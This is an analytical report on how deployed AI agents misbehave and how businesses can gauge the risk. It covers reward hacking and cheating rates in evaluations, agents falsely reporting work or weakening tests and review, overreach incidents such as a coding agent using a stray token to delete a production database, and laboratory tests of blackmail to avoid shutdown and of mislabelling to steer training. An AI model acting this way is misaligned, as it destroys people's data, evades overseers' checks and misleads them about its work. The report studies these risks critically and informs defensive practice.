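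Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking can also lead to other misbehaviour. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", in which trainers tell the model that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that exploiting it doesn't teach the model to break rules.

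Later work has found gaps in that remedy. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues reported that common fixes can hide the misbehaviour, which then reappears in particular contexts. A short trial in a chat window is therefore a poor test of an agent that will work through long tasks with many tools.

### Cheating rates in evaluations

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat without being prompted to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden flag by hacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI counted an agent as cheating if it broke those rules or left the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Another language model read the full record of each run to find attempts. It may have missed some, so AISI treats its figures as minimums.

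GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives the same figure for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so these rates correspond to 67 and 37 runs.

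A business shouldn't use these rates without adjustment. Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for a solution, which is a sensible first step in most office jobs, and attacking a system outside the exercise, which no employer would want.

AISI's findings about detection probably carry over better to business tasks. When asked about their conduct, the models didn't reliably report cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. A manager therefore can't rely on an agent's answer about whether it took shortcuts.

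Telling an agent not to cheat may not help much. In METR's 2025 tests, which Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 80% after METR added "Please do not cheat." It was 70% with "Please do not reward hack" and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) also explains why counting only successful cheating understates how often agents try to cheat. METR first looked at runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run on the same tasks and found far more cases, because many attempts had failed.

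How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered coding tasks so that an agent could pass only by cheating. Frontier models of the time often cheated, and stronger ones generally cheated more. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a hard test in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, from May 2026, found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may do so on harder versions.

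It is less clear whether stronger models cheat more overall. AISI found no such trend among the models it tested, and *SpecBench*, another 2026 test that Rogero cites, found less cheating by more capable models. AISI's explanation is that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability. If that is right, a buyer can't infer much about how much a model will cheat from another vendor's model or an earlier version.

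METR's (2026) tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how far cheating can distort a result. METR tried to measure how long a software task, in human working hours, the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR doesn't consider any of its estimates for the model robust, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

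### Weakened tests and false reports in real coding work

Real coding sessions give better evidence about business use, although most of the available ones come from developers who share their work publicly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with products such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming something was finished or working when it wasn't.

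That is about 3,600 false reports, or 18 for every 100 sessions, though one session can contain several. The count leaves out false reports that the developer didn't notice or mention, and it includes honest mistakes. In almost half of these episodes, Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from the log, so the figure measures false completion rather than reward hacking. Developers' objections became less frequent over time, but false reports made up a growing share of them.

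The research organisation Transluce set a stricter standard in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). It examined 8,600 sessions, some from its own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a collection of sessions from open-source developers. Tang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, so the two studies partly overlap. Transluce counted a case as severe if the agent's conduct was blatant or had serious consequences. It used one language model as judge and a second to challenge each severe finding. Agents severely oversold their results in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and severely weakened tests or review in 1.9%.

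In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about product decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen decisions and saved them as the user's own. In another session, the rules required a colleague's approval and a passing automated check before new code could join the main version. The agent switched off both rules, merged its code and switched the rules back on. A third agent planned to turn off error checking in test files because that was quicker than fixing the errors.

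Changing a test isn't always cheating, since tests can be wrong. Transluce asks whether the changed test could still catch the fault it was written to catch. Adding a missing field to the test data meets this standard, while deleting the check that failed does not.

The 1.9% figure for weakened review is uncertain because almost half of the severe cases came from one user, whose projects had unusually detailed review rules. Without that user, the rate would be roughly 1%. But many of the other sessions had no review process for an agent to weaken, so a company with strict rules could have a higher rate than the average.

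In customer support, the equivalent failure is an agent marking a ticket as solved without fixing the problem. The coding figures don't give a rate for this, because support agents have different tools and customers can reopen tickets. But it can happen wherever the agent decides for itself when a ticket is solved. For example, an agent that can't issue a refund can still send a polite message and close the ticket.

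Individual stories are much weaker evidence than these session counts. Art+Logic's *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Human Experts* (2026) describes an agent that steered a software firm's tests away from a bug involving money. This is plausible, but it's a single case from a firm that sells the work of human experts. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher reports often seeing agents oversell their work, but warns that this use is unusual because it often involves very hard tasks that agents work on alone for a long time.

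### What a flat revert rate can show

If coding agents often cheated in ways that broke software, companies would presumably have to undo more code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

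Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because people reverse a change only after noticing a problem, and a weakened test removes one of the usual warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of 10,000 merged changes contain a hidden shortcut, and that colleagues find and reverse one in ten of those. The 20 extra reversals would raise the company's revert rate by only 0.2 percentage points. False reports that a developer catches before merging would take up time but wouldn't appear in the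 revert rate.

The share of the company's pull requests with at least one human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

Human review of code has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote about a third as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests made by a person with AI help closed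 without explicit review.

To find out whether its agents take shortcuts, a company needs a more direct check than the revert rate. Each month, it could have someone compare the agents' claims with the logs for a random sample of finished work, including work nobody has complained about. In software, the sample should include every change an agent made to a test.

### Will an agent game a company's targets?

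The popular warning that agents will game a company's key performance indicators (KPIs) combines several situations with different risks.

Concern about reward hacking is weakest for a vendor agent whose instructions merely mention a target, such as answering customers within four minutes. Meeting the target doesn't change the agent's parameters, so its work for this business can't train it to cheat. The company that He and colleagues studied offers some reassurance. It had a public target that would have been easy to game by splitting work into tiny pieces, and AI came to write most of the code. Yet the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. However, the researchers don't report whether anyone told the agents about the target, and they didn't measure the value of the code.

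Mentioning a target becomes riskier when the user keeps pushing for a better number and the agent can reach the answers. *Chasing the Public Score* tested this using a data-sorting task with the correct answers in the agent's workspace. The user repeatedly asked for a higher score without inspecting the work. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the answers within ten rounds, with no extra training. An analyst could create the same conditions by repeatedly asking an agent for a more accurate sales forecast, with last quarter's actual sales in the same folder.

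The warning is strongest when a company fine-tunes an agent (trains an existing model further for its own purposes) with the KPI as the reward, because the company is then running the training process described above. Suppose an agent can properly fix 60% of support tickets but can mark any ticket as solved, and the reward is the number it marks. In the simplified model, the share of tickets it marks as solved without trying to fix them would rise from 5% to about 40% in five rounds.

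The damage may also go beyond the ticket system. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 points in the versions trained to cheat. No sensible company would deliberately encourage cheating, as the researchers who trained these versions did, but a badly chosen reward could have a similar effect by accident. The experiment doesn't show how large that effect would be.

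A company can get a milder version of the same problem without training anything, simply by choosing between agents according to a KPI. In this invented example, it tries three sets of instructions for a support agent:

| Instructions | Tickets marked solved | Tickets actually fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 72% |
| B | 71% | 70% |
| C | 88% | 61% |

If the company sees only the middle column, it will pick C, the worst of the three. It can make the same mistake when choosing a vendor by benchmark score. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known software test. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A buyer who picked the agent for its score would have been paying partly for its ability to find published answers, which doesn't help with a company's private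 code.

Companies that train or select agents on a KPI should therefore choose one that the agent can't meet just by declaring success. For support tickets, that could be whether the customer writes again about the same problem within two weeks, with a person checking a random sample. For code, it could be a set of tests that the agent can neither read nor edit. These measures are slower and cost more than counting closed tickets, and an agent may still find a way around them. According to Rogero's review, the remedy researchers agree on most is making tests and environments harder to exploit, which reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

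## Deployed agents that exceed their instructions

When a coding agent weakens a test, the company ends up with worse code than it thinks it has, but someone can usually repair it. An agent that exceeds its instructions in a live system can do more harm, because a deletion or a cancelled booking takes effect at once. The best-documented business case comes from PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on while doing a routine job in a different part of the system.

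### What the agent did at PocketOS

The two most detailed accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the company was still trying to recover its data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* comes from Railway, which hosted the database. The accounts give the same order of events and differ mainly on who was at fault.

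The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, it ran into a credential mismatch (roughly, a login that didn't fit the system it was for). The agent could have stopped and asked, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's contents.

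To do that, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, which programs use to send commands to the hosting company. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could do anything else. But the token gave full access to PocketOS's Railway account.

Crane blames Railway for this, saying its tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace or project were available, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because Crane's main complaint is about what a token can do, and the narrower tokens mostly limit where it works. PocketOS could apparently have created a token for one project, but not a simple one that could only change domains.

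The agent then sent a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's API carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API had no such delay. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, when in fact the volume held production data.

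The backups disappeared too, because Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups with the volume. Railway's *Backups* documentation includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS's most recent remaining copy was three months old.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published the answer as a confession. News coverage emphasized the confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause. The model wrote it after the event, in reply to a question that assumed a fault, and it may not reflect what led to the action. It is more useful as a source for the agent's safety rule, which it quotes and which prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is software that tracks versions of code, and a request to a hosting company's API isn't a git command. The agent plainly broke the spirit of the rule, but whoever wrote it was trying to prevent a different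 kind of accident.

### How much data PocketOS lost

Reports range from "all their data" recovered to significant permanent loss. Most of the difference comes from when each source was writing.

According to Crane's post, Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible a little over 30 hours after the deletion, so PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup. Rental firms had customers at the counter on Saturday morning and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer clients who no longer had accounts in the restored database.

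On 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive had been in touch to say the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters such as fires and hardware failures. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

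Some later summaries don't mention the recovery and probably repeat the first version of the story. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from a security research firm, still described large gaps in the data on 4 May. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident tracker, lists "significant data loss". PocketOS most likely went without three months of records for about three days and then got back all or nearly all of them. Railway said all of them were recovered, but Crane, in a short message, didn't say whether anything was missing.

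The recovery also depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In a later Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad asked for the same recovery after a command run inside a database wiped a business's bookings and financial records. The reply was that Railway's safeguard covers the loss of a whole volume and can't reverse a command inside a working database. If the PocketOS agent had emptied the database instead of deleting the volume that stored it, the three-month-old backup might have been all that was left.

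### Replit and a course website

In July 2025, before the PocketOS incident, an agent from the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a software company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025), the agent then apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". Whatever form the freeze took, it didn't remove the agent's access to the database.

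A case from early 2026 looks similar, but the agent seems to have been doing its assigned job with wrong information about what it was deleting. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish the real parts of the site from duplicates that were safe to remove. It erased the live site, including years of course data, which Grigorev later recovered with help from Amazon's support staff. He accepted much of the blame for letting the agent make and run the changes from start to finish.

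### The disputed outages at Amazon

Amazon rejects much of the press coverage of AI and the company's outages, so it helps to separate the disputed facts from the argument about blame.

The Financial Times reported that a service of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers hadn't asked for approval. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them.

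Amazon attributed the outage to user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (the set of permissions attached to a user) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

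None of this contradicts the report that Kiro chose the deletion, which Amazon's statement doesn't address. The two sides seem to describe the same event but emphasize different causes. But they disagree about whether there was a second outage. Employees told the newspaper that an earlier tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in one. Amazon first replied that the incident hadn't touched a "customer facing AWS service", then said the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false.

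A separate dispute concerns the role of AI in outages on Amazon's shopping site. The site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One outage lasted almost six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that an internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". Amazon says that only one of the outages it reviewed involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one outage, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. Nolan cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI was removed from the briefing note before the meeting, which could have been a correction or an attempt to play the matter down.

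If Amazon's description is right, the tool in the shopping-site incident gave advice and a person acted on it, so the tool didn't overreach. The December outage is a better example of overreach, but it is a single event, and Amazon's engineers had asked Kiro to make changes.

### A forum post at Meta and a gym waiting list

The security alert at Meta in March 2026 also depended on a person who took bad advice. According to The Information, which had seen Meta's incident report, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, and for about two hours, unauthorised staff could access sensitive company and user data.

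Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level, and the post was labeled as AI-generated, according to The Decoder. In *Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* (Down, 2026), Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human could also have given wrong advice. Meta also said that the agent took no technical action apart from posting, according to Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1*. The agent overreached by publishing something its user had wanted only for private analysis, and the exposure came from what an employee did next, though short summaries of the case often give the impression that the agent itself exposed the data.

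In a case from August 2026, an Australian man, Andrew, asked an agent built on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can act on its own, to book gym classes. The agent found that it could book much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's report that the booking system did not check who could cancel a reservation. The agent said it had "tested" this on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through.

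The agent had no practice version of the gym's system, so its test removed a real person from a live list. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), notes in its alert about the case that the agent couldn't reverse the removal and that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved it. But he had asked for the result, which made it easier for the agent to arrive at the method.

Booking systems with missing checks are common enough for this story to be plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, where the hosting company confirmed the main facts. The alert summarises a report by ABC News and doesn't say whether the agency checked it. Readers of Schneier's blog doubted the account, one because its source had a financial interest in AI, and another because the gym's system would have had to be remarkably insecure. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026)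 also says the agent could book months ahead, while the passage Schneier quotes says several weeks.

### Anthropic's incident log

Most public cases went badly wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some more ordinary ones from Anthropic's log of misbehaviour by agents that its own staff use. The log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a production database.

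Some of the examples, which Anthropic adapted for publication, start from a vague request. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of code, and the agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local ones. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it without confirming whose it was.

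Other cases start when an agent meets an obstacle. One agent got a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Another retried a software release that a safety check had blocked, using an option that skips the check.

Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by four causes. An agent can overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, for example by using a credential it happened to find. It can make an honest mistake, such as believing that a shared resource is only for testing. It can follow planted instructions, or the model can be misaligned and have a goal of its own. When Anthropic published the log, it said it had not seen a misaligned model cause such actions in practice.

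The PocketOS incident involved both of the first two causes. The agent was overeager in looking for a token and using it, and it mistakenly believed the deletion would affect only staging. A company that fixes only one of these causes is still exposed to the other. Clearer labels on production systems might have prevented the mistake, but the agent would still have looked for tokens.

The log shows what overreach looks like in everyday work, and it can include actions that caused no disaster and drew no press coverage. It doesn't show how often overreach happens, because Anthropic chose the examples to explain a new product feature that blocks such actions. Anthropic also collected 52 real overeager actions to test the feature, but it didn't say how many sessions it had searched to find them, so they don't give a rate either.

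### An obstacle, some unintended access and an irreversible step

In several of these cases, an agent meets an obstacle, finds access that nobody meant it to use, and takes a step that it can't undo. The table compares the four incidents reported in the most detail.

| Case | Obstacle | Access the agent used | What people or systems contributed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Credential mismatch | A token from an unrelated file | Unrestricted token, instant deletion, backups in the same volume | Data back after about three days |
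| AWS, December 2025 | A fault to fix | An engineer's permissions, broader than expected | Misconfigured role, no second approval | Service back after 13 hours |
| Meta | None reported | Ability to post on a forum | An employee followed the advice | Data exposed for about two hours |
| Gym booking | A waiting list | A missing check in the booking system | The user asked to move up the list | Agent couldn't restore the other customer |

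The PocketOS and gym cases fit the whole sequence. The AWS outage fits less well, because the agent used permissions that came with its assignment, even if they were broader than Amazon intended. The Meta incident hardly fits. A company that watches only for agents searching for passwords would miss some overreach, including an agent that publishes a draft through a channel it can already use.

It is also hard to divide the blame between the model and its surroundings. IANS attributes the PocketOS loss to human design choices and says the core failure wasn't rogue AI. Amazon similarly says the same thing could happen by hand. Both are right about the size of the loss. With a limited token, a delayed deletion or a separate backup, PocketOS would have lost perhaps an hour, even if the agent had made the same bad choice.

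But this doesn't explain why the agent sent the command. Railway's API had always run deletions immediately, and Abdelwahab says that automated scripts relied on this. A script sends only the commands that someone wrote into it, so it doesn't respond to a failed login by searching the disk for another token. The existing weakness became much more dangerous once PocketOS introduced an agent that could improvise.

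Comparing the agent with a competent employee who had the same access is a fairer test of how much the model contributed. Few engineers would delete a storage volume to fix a login problem without first checking what was on it. The AWS case is less clear, because rebuilding an environment from scratch is a normal way to repair cloud systems. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist whom Down interviewed, points out that an engineer with two years at a company remembers which systems customers depend on and what breaks at night. An agent has this information only if someone puts it in the instructions, and even then it may lose track of it. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't check this because it published no error rates for either people or agents.

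### How the field cases compare with the lab cases

The PocketOS incident began much like the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents. In both cases, agents were stuck on tasks they couldn't complete and used credentials that people had left exposed.

OpenAI's agents needed days, previously unknown software flaws and help from one another, whereas the PocketOS agent worked alone and needed only a valid token. It didn't have to bypass any security controls, because Railway's system treated the request like any other from PocketOS. In the earlier formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds is close to one when the agent holds a valid token.

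Unlike OpenAI's test agents, the PocketOS agent was a commercial product, with the vendor's instructions and PocketOS's own safety rules in place. The case therefore shows that overreach isn't limited to tests in which a laboratory switches the safeguards off. It doesn't show that product safeguards are useless, because nobody knows how many similar deletions they have prevented.

Irregular, the company that built the hacking exercises for Anthropic and Meta, has produced evidence that falls between the two settings. In March 2026, it reported that agents given ordinary tasks in a simulated company had worked around security controls without being asked.

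Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that agents in business use also tend to work around obstacles, often without needing the technical skill seen in the lab cases.

### Counts of incidents

These stories can't tell a buyer how common overreach is. Several organisations have tried to count it, and their figures need careful reading.

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, reviewed 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for Cyera, which sells data-security software. They judged 344 relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system caused harm in a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

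The 188 cases are 2.6% of all the reports and 55% of the relevant ones, but neither figure is a failure rate, because the number of tasks agents carried out over the same period is missing. A total of 188 harmful cases would be alarming out of a million tasks but reassuring out of ten billion. The reports also over-represent dramatic public incidents, as Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge.

The count is rough. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and grouped the reports before people reviewed them. The three main categories add up to 218 cases rather than 188, and the text and the chart give different figures for financial harm, 19 and 10. Some cases involve robotaxis that stopped in traffic, which have little to do with office agents. The AWS outage is listed as an agent's decision, with no mention of Amazon's objections. Other cases each rest on one user's complaint on GitHub. In one of them, the user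 reported that Claude Code moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between accounts when asked only to close a trading position.

Halamish and Tokarev also found a sharp rise. They counted 27 cases from January to November 2025 and many more from December on, when businesses were adopting more autonomous coding tools. They attribute the rise to agents having more freedom to act. That may be part of the cause, but more users and more press interest would produce the same rise even if each agent became safer.

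The collection is more useful for showing which kinds of harm to expect. Of 137 cases with real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or code, and in almost all of those a coding agent could run destructive commands without asking anyone first. PocketOS, Replit and the examples in Anthropic's log fit this pattern. But deletions are unusually easy to notice, so less noticeable damage, such as invented records, probably makes up a larger share of the real total than it does of the collection, which has 23 such cases.

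Another collection, of 698 incidents drawn from public transcripts, has a similar weakness. People choose which sessions to make public, and a session in which an agent wipes a folder is more interesting to share than one in which it renames the folder correctly. Such a collection can show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but not in what share of sessions.

### Surveys of companies

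A survey avoids part of this problem by also counting companies where nothing happened. The most quoted one, by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), reports that agents have acted outside their intended scope at 65% of enterprises. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) says that EMA produced the survey for Cequence Security. Cequence sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if companies find the number worrying.

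The 65% includes both actual effects and near misses. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents (about 59 of 202) reported a measurable effect on their organisation, and 36% (about 72) reported a near miss that someone caught in time. Just over a third knew of no such action, and 1% weren't sure.

Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the respondents as technology and security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. All of the organisations were deploying or evaluating agents. The result is therefore weak evidence about small firms like PocketOS. Some of the organisations may also have had few or no agents in regular use, which could make the percentage lower than it would be among full deployers.

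The survey counts organisations rather than agents or tasks, so a bank with one odd action in ten million runs counts the same as a retailer whose agent misbehaves every day. Large organisations run many agents, so most of them could report at least one case even if the error rate were very low. In a hypothetical case where an agent oversteps once in 100,000 tasks on average, a company that runs 100,000 tasks a year has about a 63% chance of at least one incident. The headline figure is therefore consistent with agents that almost always behave well.

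The figure could also be too low. Mascellino reports that 47% of the respondents had no reliable list of their agents, and that just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what an agent had done in the past 30 days. Some of those who reported no out-of-scope actions may therefore have been unable to see them. Only about 32% said they could automatically detect and contain such an action within minutes, which would still have been too slow for a deletion that took nine seconds.

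A second survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, shows how much the wording of questions matters. It found that 53% of organisations had experienced an agent exceeding its permissions, according to BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations*, while only 8% of respondents said their agents never do so. The other 39% or so presumably include people who didn't know, so the 8% figure doesn't mean that 92% have had a violation. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the study.

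The surveys suggest that overreach isn't limited to a few careless start-ups. But they don't show how likely an agent is to attempt it in a single run, which a company needs to know to calculate its own risk. Estimating that likelihood also requires counting the sessions without an attempt, and the vendors and companies that monitor agents at scale are in the best position to do so.

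## Scheming, sabotage and risks that stay with the developer

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a login problem. A scheming agent could send the same command to serve a goal of its own that it hides from the company. The damage would be the same, but the defences differ. Better instructions can reduce overreach, but a scheming agent might follow them until it had a good chance to break them.

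### Evidence that separates scheming from overreach

A lie alone doesn't show that an agent is scheming, because agents also lie to make a job look finished. The purpose the agent's action served is more useful evidence. If the action only helped with the assigned task, overreach is the simpler explanation. Scheming becomes more plausible if the action served a purpose nobody had asked for, such as keeping the agent running, and if the agent passed over an acceptable alternative and hid what it did.

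*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) uses similar evidence to judge agents in simulated workplaces: what the model seemed to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed across slightly different versions of the scenario. Comparing versions is probably the most reliable method, since written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour.

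One of their experiments makes such a comparison. A model had to label transcripts in which another model refused an instruction, for example to help run a surveillance system. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would be used for this training instead, the rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the model was apparently choosing labels for their effect on training, although its task was only to label the transcripts correctly.

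A company can't easily run this kind of test after an incident. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A customer has no access to the training data, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

Most of the known cases look like overreach. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concludes that the models in OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer incidents stayed focused on their assigned tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder conduct of the same kind, such as Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool and working around a restriction to reach data that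 required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

Some critics don't find this reassuring. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls breaking restrictions to complete a task the most classic alignment failure and rejects monitoring as a lasting solution. His warning is fair for developers, whose models keep getting more capable. The distinction is still useful to buyers, because overreach usually begins with an obstacle that they can find and often remove.

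### The 2025 blackmail tests

The best-known evidence that agents might act against a company comes from tests Anthropic published in June 2025. Its researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies as agents with access to email. In the scenario VentureBeat describes, Claude learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude threatened to send details of the affair to the board and others unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

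Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, according to Fortune (2025). GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a deliberately extreme scenario, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* also covers corporate espionage tests, in which models leaked sensitive information to competitors.

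The 96% blackmail rate does not estimate how often agents would blackmail anyone in a real office, because the scenarios gave the model a goal, a threat, a secret and a deadline, and left it no harmless way to succeed. Anthropic found, in a passage Willison quotes, that models misbehaved when this was the only way to reach their goals. Few companies would tell an agent when it will be removed and also give it material for blackmail.

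A reasonable defense of the tests is that they were meant to find how far a model would go. A model that would fail at its task rather than blackmail someone is safer than one that wouldn't, even if neither ever faces that choice at work. Developers also want to find such behavior before they give agents more authority. These are good reasons to run the tests, but the results don't measure how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

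The results are now out of date for Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the evaluation, meaning it never blackmailed. Anthropic thinks the main cause of the earlier behaviour was a gap in safety training. Most of that training used chat conversations without tools, and it failed to remove tendencies the model already had from its initial training on text.

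Training on examples very similar to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding reasoning about values and ethics to those examples reduced it to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. It prefers this approach because the conversations don't resemble the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

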